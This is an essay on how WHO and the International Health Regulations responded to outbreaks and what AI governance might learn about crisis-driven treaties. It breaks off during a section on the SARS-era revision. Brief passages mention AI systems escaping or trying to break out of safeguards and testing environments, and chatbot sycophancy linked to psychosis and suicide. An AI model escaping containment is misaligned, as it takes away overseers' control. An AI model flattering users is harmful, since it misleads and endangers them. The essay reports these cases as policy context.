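# How Global Health Governance Responded to Pandemic Warning Shots, and What AI Regulation Can Learn

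## Outbreaks, AI incidents and the meaning of a warning shot

Global health governance is the organisations, laws and practices through which states deal with diseases that cross borders. Its central parts are the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, and the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on how countries detect, report and respond to health threats that could spread abroad. Since 2002, four outbreaks have exposed serious faults in this system: severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), the H1N1 influenza pandemic, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and COVID-19. Governments rewrote the IHR after SARS and amended them after COVID-19, but after H1N1 and Ebola they commissioned reviews without changing the rules.

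Many people who work on regulating artificial intelligence (AI) expect governments to agree on strong international rules only after something goes visibly wrong with an AI system. Whether this expectation is reasonable depends partly on how governments responded to earlier alarms. Global health has had four in two decades, all under the same organisation, which makes them easier to compare than a reactor accident and a financial crash.

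### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger clear to governments and the public without being the full catastrophe. Writers on AI use the phrase loosely. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* distinguishes a broad sense, covering any AI-caused event that inspires concern, from a narrow one that requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. If an AI system tried to break out of its safeguards and its operators caught it before it did any damage, that would be a warning shot only in the broad sense.

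The broad sense of "warning shot" better suits a comparison with health, but it covers three kinds of event, and governments may well react to them differently. One is actual harm, where people die or lose something important. SARS, for example, killed hundreds of people and showed how fast a new respiratory virus could spread.

A near miss causes little or no harm but reveals a failure that could cause serious harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) ran ten AI incidents through a set of tests for deciding which ones deserve international attention. In one, a platform for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had left its database exposed. The paper scored the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, and the harm someone could have done by exploiting the flaw at 4 to 5.

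A demonstration of capability shows that a system can do something that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it need not involve any failure. The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a hypothetical drone with AI-written software that beats ten drones running the previous best software. Nobody gets hurt, but the essay raises the concern that any air force watching would respond by investing more.

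All four outbreaks belong to the first kind, so the health record is direct evidence only of how governments respond to actual harm. Extrapolating from it to near misses or demonstrations probably overestimates how strongly governments would respond, since a ward full of patients is harder to ignore than an exposed database.

The essayist Gwern argues that the term "warning shot" is circular in practice, because people say they will believe in a risk once an event convinces them of it, which commits them to nothing. Separating the event from the response avoids this problem. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* does so by calling a warning shot successful only if effective action follows, so an unsuccessful one still counts as a warning shot. By this definition, Ebola in West Africa was a warning shot even though it led to no new binding rule. The objection still has some force, because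 someone has to judge when a danger has become "plain", and people disagree about that in the case of AI.

### WHO and its two ways of making law

WHO began work in 1948, under a constitution that 61 states had signed two years earlier. Its member states make decisions at the annual World Health Assembly, to which each sends up to three delegates. The Assembly sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the permanent staff and may not take instructions from any government. Governments therefore make the law through the Assembly, while the Director-General and staff administer it. Keeping these roles separate helps when reading complaints about what "WHO" did or failed to do.

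The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the Assembly two ways to make binding law. One is the ordinary treaty, which the Assembly adopts by a two-thirds vote. The treaty binds a member only when that member accepts it under its own constitutional procedures, which in many countries means a vote in parliament. Members do not have to accept, but each must take up the question within eighteen months and send the Assembly its reasons if it declines.

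The other way is to adopt regulations, where the default is reversed and a government that does nothing has consented. Once the Assembly has adopted regulations and the Director-General has given notice, they bind every member except those that reject them, or accept them with stated reservations, before a deadline. But the constitution limits regulations to five subjects, which are measures against the international spread of disease and four technical matters, such as the naming of diseases and the labelling of medicines.

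*The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025), a legal study of the latest amendments, explains the reasoning behind this unusual arrangement. In 1951, the drafters of WHO's first disease regulations wanted rules that could keep up with rapid changes in medicine and transport, and hoped to avoid what they called the "cumbrous procedure of special international conferences and ratifications".

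A small set of amendments from 2022 shows how the opt-out rule works. WHO told governments that they had until 1 December 2023 to object, that any later objection "shall have no effect", and that the changes would come into force on 31 May 2024. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia objected in time. The changes took effect for everyone else without further action on their part. The amendments were meant to speed up the procedure itself. States now have ten months to object to an amendment instead of eighteen, and amendments take effect after twelve months instead of twenty-four.

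Two recent texts show how much time this saves. The Assembly adopted a much larger set of IHR amendments on 1 June 2024, and they came into force for most states on 19 September 2025, less than sixteen months later. WHO records that the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, on 20 May 2025. As of December 2026, more than eighteen months later, the agreement is not yet open for signature and binds no state.

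This comparison makes regulations look somewhat better than they are, because the treaty deals with harder subjects and still lacks an annex. The opt-out procedure also causes problems when parliaments must approve changes. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve first. A short deadline can lead a government to formally reject amendments it would have accepted with more time.

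The same default gives the IHR their wide reach. They have 197 states parties, and it is hard to imagine so many governments getting a disease-control treaty through their legislatures within a year or two. No organisation has a comparable power over AI, so a worldwide AI rule that bound states would currently have to start as a treaty, which states would join one at a time.

### How the alarm works

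Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), notification is a state's formal report to WHO of an event that may concern other countries. The state must send it within 24 hours of assessing the event. An "event" can be an outbreak of disease or an occurrence that only creates a potential for disease, so the duty can arise before anyone falls ill.

In verification, WHO hears of a possible outbreak from a source other than the government, such as a doctor, journalist or laboratory, and asks the state to confirm or deny it. WHO needs this second channel because the government best placed to report an outbreak often has the most to lose from reporting it, especially in trade and tourism.

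An international emergency (in full, a "public health emergency of international concern") is the formal alarm. The IHR define it as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether an event meets that test, after consulting the state concerned and hearing a committee of outside experts. Neither the state nor the committee has a veto. Since September 2025, the Director-General has also been able to declare a pandemic emergency, which is a higher level of alarm.

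WHO describes its task after a declaration as developing and recommending the critical health measures for its members to carry out, but these recommendations are not binding.

### Binding rules without police or fines

The duty to notify, by contrast, is binding. A state that withholds news of a reportable outbreak violates international law, and other states can hold that against it. But WHO has little power to enforce the duty. It cannot fine a government, and its staff cannot investigate inside a country that refuses them. It can apply pressure mainly by sharing information. If a state turns down an offer of help and the danger is serious enough, the IHR encourage WHO to tell other states what it knows. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly suspend a member's vote for unpaid dues or in "exceptional circumstances", but it does not mention late outbreak reports.

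A state's duties under the IHR can therefore depend on a single word. States are obliged to notify WHO of a potential international emergency (they "shall"), but only encouraged to keep it advised (they "should") when they have too little information to tell whether an event qualifies. Phelan and Gostin point out that negotiators in 2024 chose "should" deliberately, and attribute such choices to governments' wish to protect their sovereignty. They also note that the IHR got their first compliance mechanism that year, a committee of states created to help countries carry out the rules. Its mandate bars it from punishing countries.

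The rules' binding status has a real, though modest, effect. Every party must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour and name an authority responsible for putting the rules into effect at home. An official who wants to report an outbreak against a trade ministry's wishes can point to a legal duty and a 24-hour deadline. The effect is strongest in governments that already care about keeping their word.

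### The four outbreaks in figures

The counts below are official ones, rounded.

| Outbreak | Dates | Reported cases | Reported deaths | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2002–2003 | About 8,100 | 774 | Complete revision of the IHR in 2005 |
| H1N1 influenza | 2009–2010 | No full count | About 18,500, laboratory-confirmed | Expert review, no new binding rules |
| Ebola in West Africa | 2014–2016 | About 28,600 | About 11,300 | Expert reviews, no new binding rules |
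| COVID-19 | From December 2019; international emergency January 2020 to May 2023 | More than 770 million | More than 7 million | IHR amendments in 2022 and 2024; Pandemic Agreement adopted in 2025, not in force |

Official counts miss many deaths. Most people who caught H1N1 never had a laboratory test, and later statistical estimates put its death toll in the hundreds of thousands. For COVID-19, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a range of 15 to 35 million excess deaths, at least twice the reported figure.

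Even with that uncertainty, the size of the disaster does not predict how much new law followed. SARS killed the fewest people of the four and led to the most thorough rewriting of the rules. Ebola killed about fifteen times as many and led to no new binding rules. The reform after SARS had a head start, since member states had been asking for a revision of the old regulations since 1995. Four cases cannot establish what does drive the result, but they are enough to cast doubt on the idea that a bad enough event produces strong rules by itself.

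### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so the models that count are meant to change as AI advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and includes agents and robots built on such models. This flexibility makes a law that uses the definition less certain, because a company cannot check a number to see whether a rule applies to it.

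An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, contributes to it, or behaves in a way that could have caused it. The last part of that definition is contested. Qiao and colleagues count only events with consequences, such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. An AI system's escape attempt that engineers stop in time would not qualify. Gomez and colleagues cite work by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which found that laws and incident databases differ on whether near misses count or harm must have occurred. The reporting laws in the European Union and California mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

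A state must tell WHO about an occurrence that could cause disease abroad, but a developer whose model nearly caused a disaster may not have to report it to anyone. If the developer doesn't report it, the near miss cannot serve as a warning to anyone outside the company.

As of December 2026, no global body receives mandatory reports of AI incidents. Qiao and colleagues reviewed 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that only about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for reporting risks across borders.

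## Four views on whether AI incidents will bring stronger international rules

People who study AI governance disagree about whether a serious incident would push governments to create the cross-border duties that are missing today. One group expects a crisis to make global rules possible for the first time. Another expects agreement only where the right institutions and interests are already in place. A third thinks governments will mostly fail to respond, and a fourth thinks stronger international rules would be a mistake even if everyone could agree on them.

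The global debate over how far governments should regulate AI intensified in 2026 after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

### A crisis could make global rules possible

The most developed case for this is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. The paper first explains why years of summits and declarations have produced so little binding law. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by itself, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Countries such as Britain want investment and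 worry that strict rules would deter it. Regulators also have far less money than the industry. The European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, while industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026 alone.

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles will help, because a lack of foresight isn't the problem. They think a crisis might help, because it changes what each party wants. If AI failures froze the financial markets of several countries at once, governments could find inaction worse than cooperation. Leaders would have little time to decide, and ministries and lobbyists would have less time to block a deal. Crisis conditions, they write, "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". The effect fades as attention shifts and the interests that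 opposed a deal regroup, so a government that already has a draft agreement has a large advantage over one that starts writing after the crisis.

Their best case is the financial crisis of 2007–08. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and all the major economies had failing banks at the same time. Governments turned the G20 into the main forum for economic coordination and created the Financial Stability Board to watch over the system. Regulators also agreed on Basel III, a common set of standards for how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to four things:

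- The harm hit all the major powers alike.
- Experts understood how it spread.
- Central banks and finance ministries already existed.
- Those bodies could act without waiting for the usual approvals.

Basel III is a slightly awkward precedent for binding AI rules, though, because it is not a treaty. National regulators write its standards into their own law, and no international body can force them to.

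The second case is WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain centralised its handling of cyber emergencies afterwards, but very little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the absence of any institution with jurisdiction. They credit the attack with clarifying which targets states regard as off limits, but the United Nations norms on this date from 2015, so the attack can at most have reinforced them.

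Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a cautionary example. Its scale and urgency should have brought governments together, but they argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, while WHO had no means of enforcing anything. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the pandemic produced little or no durable international architecture. This understates the legal changes, since states have amended the IHR and adopted the Pandemic Agreement, though the agreement is not in force.

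Based on these cases, they advise states to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties. States would agree on the scope, main duties and technical vocabulary before a crisis. They would write the text in modules, so that governments could choose the parts that suit the crisis when it comes, and they would rely on existing enforcement bodies. The model is an American-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases. It was ready years before countries agreed on the phase-down at Kigali in 2016.

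Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to agree in advance on "red lines", meaning risks that nobody should be allowed to take. They would give national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, a formal role in emergencies and set up hotlines like the one between Moscow and Washington.

Wilkinson and colleagues would let negotiators postpone the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until governments are ready to approve the text, which looks risky. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement also put off a hard question by leaving it to an annex, and the agreement still lacks that annex.

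Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, base their confidence on precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that "we have governed global risks before", from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Four days later, The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, published AI principles that cite the limits on nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer.

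These precedents show that governments can reach such agreements, but not what leads them to do so. The Elders have been asking for an international AI safety body since May 2023, as Robinson recalled in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. Although their members are unusually well connected, more than three years of asking has not produced such a body, which is roughly what Wilkinson and colleagues would predict.

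Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want to start building an international AI agency immediately because they think the technology is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states. Their disagreement with Chatham House is smaller than the title suggests, since Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "second-best" and would also prefer rules that came before any disaster. In practice, the two sides differ on whether to put scarce diplomatic effort into building an agency now or drafting rules for later use.

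### Agreement follows only where the groundwork exists

A shock can be enormous and still lead to no agreement. People who stress this point think that a warning shot brings new international rules only when most of the following are already in place:

- **A capable institution.** Some body has the technical expertise to draft a treaty quickly and enough standing with rival governments to bring them into one room.
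- **Clear attribution.** Nobody can plausibly dispute what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm.** The damage reaches several countries, so that each has its own reason to want a rule.
- **Political alignment.** The governments that matter gain more from agreeing than from holding out.
- **Available solutions.** Someone has already worked out a technical fix or a policy that governments could adopt soon.

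The reasoning behind this list draws heavily on the political scientist John Kingdon, who described policy-making as three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, officials and the public come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a shocking statistic. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals, usually for years and without attention from anyone in power. The political stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time. Passing a law still depends on people Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", who wait with a favourite proposal and attach it to the problem while the window is open.

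A disaster therefore supplies only one of the three streams. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 illustrates this. It reached 100 million users in two months and made AI a problem that politicians had to talk about. Countries set up AI safety institutes, and the EU changed its draft AI Act. But the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a non-binding declaration.

Kingdon based his model on policy-making inside the United States government. A treaty is harder to achieve because the policy window has to be open in many countries at once, and the public mood may favour action in one country but blaming foreigners in another.

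#### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry offers something close to a controlled comparison. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout drifted across much of Europe. Soviet leaders tried to conceal the accident. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured abnormally high radiation. Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, and did not give a full account until late August.

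By the end of September, five months after the explosion, states had adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to give early notification of an accident that could affect other countries, similar to the notification requirement under the IHR. The other covers emergency assistance.

Five months is very fast for a treaty, during the Cold War or at any other time. The United Nations needed nine years to negotiate the Convention on the Law of the Sea, though that text is far larger. The IAEA employed nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so governments did not have to argue about who should host the talks or whose scientists to believe. It also helped that the Soviet leadership had begun to promote openness and was under heavy pressure from its neighbours.

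Seven years earlier, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry founded an institute in which operators inspect one another's plants and compare their performance. Other governments sent observers, asked for the American reports and reviewed their own emergency plans, but did not negotiate a treaty.

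The IAEA already existed in 1979, so its existence cannot explain the difference, but cross-border harm probably can. Three Mile Island revealed faults that one country could fix alone, whereas Chernobyl revealed that no state had a duty to warn its neighbours. An incident that produces no international rule can still provide a template for a later one, as Three Mile Island did. In 1982 the IAEA began sending review teams to plants whose governments invited them, and after Chernobyl the world's nuclear operators formed an association modelled on the American institute.

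The Fukushima accident of 2011 is harder to fit into this scheme. It received the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl, its cause was clear, and the IAEA could convene talks, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Perhaps the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap in international law. If so, the response to a warning also depends on what existing law lacks.

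#### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry lobbied against regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances under the protocol, compared with 1990 levels.

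The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was only one reason countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol. The UN Environment Programme had already built a forum for negotiation, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, was good at brokering compromises. DuPont, a major producer of CFCs, now stood to gain from a phase-out because it had substitutes to sell. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation but backed a strong treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing. The protocol began with modest cuts that the parties could tighten later, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join.

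This case is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that governments can respond to evidence of a growing danger before it has done much visible damage, at least when compliance is cheap. The evidence was measurements of the ozone hole, and no country could point to large numbers of victims.

#### How much the conditions explain

The list is a sensible guide to what preparation should cover, but it is weaker as a way to predict outcomes, because its supporters drew it from the same few cases it is supposed to explain. "Political alignment" is the most doubtful item, since the clearest sign that governments' interests aligned is that they reached an agreement. COVID-19 also complicates the list, because states strengthened the IHR even though the virus's origin was disputed and the United States and China were at odds.

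AI most obviously lacks an institution like the IAEA. Attribution would also be harder than it was for Chernobyl, where the fallout led back to one reactor. If an AI trading agent helped crash a market, the developer might blame the bank that deployed it, the bank might blame the model, and both might blame a hacker.

This account shares much with the Chatham House paper, which also treats existing institutions and agreement on the facts as conditions for stronger rules. The two differ on whether a crisis can itself align governments' interests. The 2008 financial crash seems to have done so, because every major economy was losing money in the same way. COVID-19 also threatened every country, but governments still had many disputes.

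### Warning shots change little

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has called for a halt to frontier AI development, made the best-known pessimistic argument in 2022. It is based on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it. In early 2021, he had been telling people worried about AI to put everything they could into pandemic policy as a practice run. His reasoning went roughly like this.

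COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, which should have been ample warning about dangerous pathogens. Stopping the riskiest research should be relatively easy, because governments provide much of the money and hardly anyone profits from the work. Yet by Soares's account, the capable people who tried to stop it achieved almost nothing. Governments kept funding the research and put no serious money into measures that might help in the next pandemic. Restricting AI would be harder, because enormous commercial interests favour pressing ahead and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Since governments did not stop the pathogen research even after a real disaster, there is little reason to expect them to succeed with AI.

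Soares criticized plans that depend on governments responding well to an AI disaster, though he did not claim that governments never do anything useful. He argued that anyone relying on such a plan has to explain why sensible advice would have more influence then than it did in 2021. He had some sympathy for the answer that today's young advisers will be senior officials by then, but he doubted that even well-placed advisers change very much.

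The most direct objection among the early replies to this argument was that governments have responded strongly to other dangers, sometimes before any harm occurred. They repaired their computers ahead of the year 2000. The United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme, set up a system for tracking asteroids, and reorganised much of its security policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this view, how governments respond depends on factors such as whether the danger affects decision-makers personally, whether it arrives all at once and whether a workable option is available.

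Another reply was that COVID-19 is a single case. A large government can do one thing badly and a harder thing well, so the pandemic should lower people's hopes without removing them. One respondent suggested there might still be about a 10 per cent chance that governments would behave sanely on AI.

Others questioned whether the test had been fair. Campaigners in most fields expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform, and this effort was barely two years old. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, gained the power to negotiate drug prices after an eight-year campaign costing $100 million. One respondent who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain came away thinking that influencing government was fairly easy and that too few people were trying. Another pointed out that AI companies might slow down after a warning shot even if no law changed.

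A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of those solved in these cases, and that governments would have to perform better than they ever have. The defender saw COVID-19 as the best available test of whether outside advocates could bring that about. The exchange more or less ended with the two sides disagreeing about how hard the AI problem is.

In May 2025 a US executive order paused federal funding for gain-of-function research that the government considers dangerous, which counts somewhat against Soares's view. But the order applies only to US funding and came more than five years after the outbreak began, so it gives little support for expecting a fast, coordinated response.

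*Warning shots for AI existential risk* also makes MIRI's side of the argument more specific by listing what an event would need in order to bring about effective action. The event has to happen at all, and early enough to leave time for a response. It has to be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result. A workable policy must also be ready. The event has to be sudden because of what the paper calls "frog boiling", in which people get used to each small worsening and never react to the total.

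A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be vivid enough to get the public's attention, but AI's role might be hard to prove. Investigators have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and an AI-assisted pathogen might carry no sign of how its makers designed it. The AI company's records might reveal the culprit, if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over. Doctors and researchers would also be using AI to fight the disease, so the public might well end up wanting more AI.

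Cyberattacks on essential services do better on some criteria. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States, although the attackers did not compromise the pipeline's controls. A 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community. Disruption to ordinary life seems to matter more than technical severity. Even so, the most likely reaction to an AI-driven attack is a demand for better AI defences.

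Sometimes a warning makes people compete harder. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recalls that most Americans were vaguely aware of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and missile tests, but that these had not really registered before the Sputnik satellite launched in October 1957. The shock set off the space race. Sputnik demonstrated a capability, as do many of the AI events now called warning shots.

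The public can also turn against the remedy. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that, in reaction to COVID-19, "like half" of Americans no longer wanted vaccines. The fraction is rhetorical, but the general worry is reasonable.

Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its companion page, *Will there be warning shots?*, is less categorical than Soares was in 2022. It leaves open whether more alarming events will occur and argues that humanity is unprepared to make full use of them. Its example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide.

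People who hold this view generally want governments to act at once. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) asks for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, "instead of waiting for another warning shot". But if governments cannot respond sensibly after millions of deaths, it's not obvious why they would act more drastically beforehand. The best answer is probably that there may be no later chance, which makes early action necessary but no more likely.

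### Stronger international rules are the wrong aim

Some people think a wave of new international rules after an AI incident would be bad, for three main reasons that are largely independent of one another.

The first concerns lost benefits. AI may bring large gains in medicine, science and income, and a worldwide rule would delay them everywhere at once. Rules written in a panic are also likely to be bad. A country that regulates badly can compare its results with its neighbours' and repeal its law, but a treaty commits every member to the same mistake and is much harder to change. Many poorer countries have no frontier AI companies and understandably put access to the technology ahead of rules about it.

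The second argument concerns rivalry. Wilkinson and colleagues, who reject its conclusion, write that many competitors believe the first country to build an AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board would gain an advantage no rival could overcome. If that is right, slowing down is the dangerous choice. A treaty would restrain only the governments that honour it, and checking on the others would require access to weights and training records that no leading power wants to share. Even some supporters of an international halt to superintelligence concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the halt would hurt industry and financial markets, though they think a race would be worse.

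Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". This is a strong claim. Hardly any government wants terrorists to have a better pathogen, so one would expect this subject to be among the easiest to agree on. If a deal is unrealistic even there, the prospects for general limits on frontier models are poor. However, Lewis's argument is only that agreement is out of reach, not that it would do harm.

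The third reason is disagreement over who should hold power. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that the emergency response had entrenched unelected technocrats as guardians of the financial system. Developing countries had little say in rules that affected them. An AI agency that could order shutdowns in an emergency would draw the same complaint. China also aims to build an alternative structure for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, so there may be no single body that both the United States and China would trust.

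The Elders reply, without offering evidence, that the aim of cooperation is safe and trustworthy AI and that "setting rules does not mean falling behind". Supporters of international rules have a better answer on the question of power. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, complained in a speech that a few men control AI with hardly any limits on what they can do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). If he is right, unaccountable power already exists, and the choice is whether to place any international check on it.

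The most defensible form of this opposition accepts strict national law. The United States could license its frontier developers without other countries' consent. But national law does not help much when the failure happens in another country, which is the problem that led states to create a duty to warn one another about disease.

The objections are stronger against some rules than others. A ban on superintelligence, or inspections of a company's model weights, would face all three. A duty to tell other governments about a serious incident would do little to slow innovation and would give an international body little power. Opponents would have much less to object to, though a report could still expose a security flaw or embarrass a company.

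### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this dispute depends on facts that the health record, and the shorter AI record, can help to settle:

1. Did SARS create new rules, or did it give governments a reason to finish a revision they had already begun? The Chatham House advice to keep drafts ready assumes that preparation matters a great deal.
2. Why did H1N1 and Ebola lead to expert reviews and no binding change? If the five conditions are right, at least one of them should have been missing.
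3. How much did COVID-19 add to the law while governments were quarrelling over its origin? The more it added, the harder it is to maintain that warning shots change little.
4. Can negotiators postpone the most divisive question and still finish a treaty, as the plan for off-the-shelf agreements assumes?
5. Do governments report outbreaks when the law requires it? If they often stay silent, a new duty to report AI incidents may achieve less than its supporters hope.
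6. Has WHO taken power away from states, or have states kept it too weak to do its job? Opponents of international AI rules fear the former.
7. Who learned about the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, and how soon? An event that stays inside a company cannot put pressure on any government.
8. Is there a workable design for a cross-border reporting duty that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis?
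9. Would the United States and China accept binding rules, and would rules be worth having without them?

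## How SARS led to the International Health Regulations of 2005

The World Health Assembly asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995, and WHO published an outline of the new rules six months before the first known case of SARS. The Assembly adopted a complete revision less than two years after WHO declared the outbreak contained, so those who think a limited shock can produce binding law can cite SARS as evidence. How much SARS contributed depends on what had already been written when the outbreak began.

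### Rules for three diseases

In 2002 the regulations in force dated from 1969, and countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Member states had dropped typhus and relapsing fever from the list in 1969 and smallpox in 1981. The first international conference on quarantine, held in Paris in 1851, had dealt with the same three diseases (Le Moli, 2023, *The containment bias of the WHO International Health Regulations*).

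SARS was a new viral pneumonia, so China had no duty under the IHR to report it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the outbreak a year later. Its report, *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), concludes that WHO had no authority to make China report the disease or let investigators in. WHO could investigate an outbreak only with the government's consent.

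Even for the three listed diseases, governments had good reasons not to report outbreaks. WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), the outline of the planned new rules, explains that WHO automatically published every notified case in its weekly bulletin, so a government could not ask for advice in confidence. The regulations were meant to protect countries that reported by limiting the measures that others could take against travellers and goods, but other countries often imposed embargoes anyway. India lost an estimated $1.7 billion during an outbreak of plague in 1994, which would have made governments more hesitant to report later outbreaks.

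### From the first case to containment

The first known case of SARS dates from 16 November 2002, in Guangdong Province in southern China. According to GAO's chronology, a WHO influenza expert attended a workshop in Beijing on 23 November, where a participant from Guangdong described a serious outbreak with high mortality that was affecting hospital staff. Four days later the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian system that searches news reports for signs of disease, picked up accounts of a flu outbreak in China. WHO asked the Chinese government for details in mid-December. The government replied that influenza activity was normal and that it had found no unusual strains. This may have been true, since SARS is not influenza.

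On 23 January 2003 Guangdong's health authorities wrote a report on the disease's symptoms, spread and prevention. They circulated it to hospitals in the province but did not share it with WHO or neighbouring Hong Kong. By 10 February rumours of a "strange contagious disease" had reached WHO and its partners, and on 11 February the Chinese health ministry reported about 300 cases and five deaths. China's national disease-control centre then wrongly named chlamydia, a type of bacterium, as the probable cause. A WHO team arrived in Beijing on 23 February, but the government repeatedly refused it permission to travel to Guangdong.

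By then the virus had left the mainland. On 21 February a doctor from Guangdong stayed at the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong and infected at least 16 people there, some of whom carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Toronto. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi who later died of SARS, reported an unusual illness to WHO's regional office on 28 February.

WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, fifteen weeks after the Beijing workshop. A second alert on 15 March gave the disease its name and told doctors and travellers which symptoms to look for. On 2 April WHO advised people to put off all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, which was the strictest travel advice in its history. It later extended the advice to other parts of China, and to Toronto and Taiwan.

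China admitted the WHO team to Guangdong the day after the travel advice came out. On 19 and 20 April its leaders warned officials not to cover up cases and removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Hospitals isolated patients quickly and improved their infection control, while health officials traced and quarantined close contacts. On 5 July WHO announced the outbreak was over.

The 1969 regulations gave WHO no clear legal basis for its alerts or its travel advice. Officials in Canada, Hong Kong and Taiwan complained to GAO that the evidence for the advice was weak, that WHO did not explain how it decided to issue or lift it, and that they had no time to prepare. Air traffic in the region fell by 40 to 50 per cent in April and May, although fear of the disease would have kept many people at home even without WHO's advice. Estimates of the total cost to Asian economies range from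 $11 billion to $18 billion, and the higher figure is roughly $2 million for each person infected.

### A revision already eight years old

When the Assembly called for new regulations in May 1995, it was mainly worried about the return of infectious diseases and the growth of air travel. Experts met that December to review what had gone wrong during recent outbreaks of cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire. Their first idea was to replace the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, which are sets of symptoms such as fever with bleeding. Doctors can report a syndrome before a laboratory has identified its cause, so the rules would also cover new diseases.

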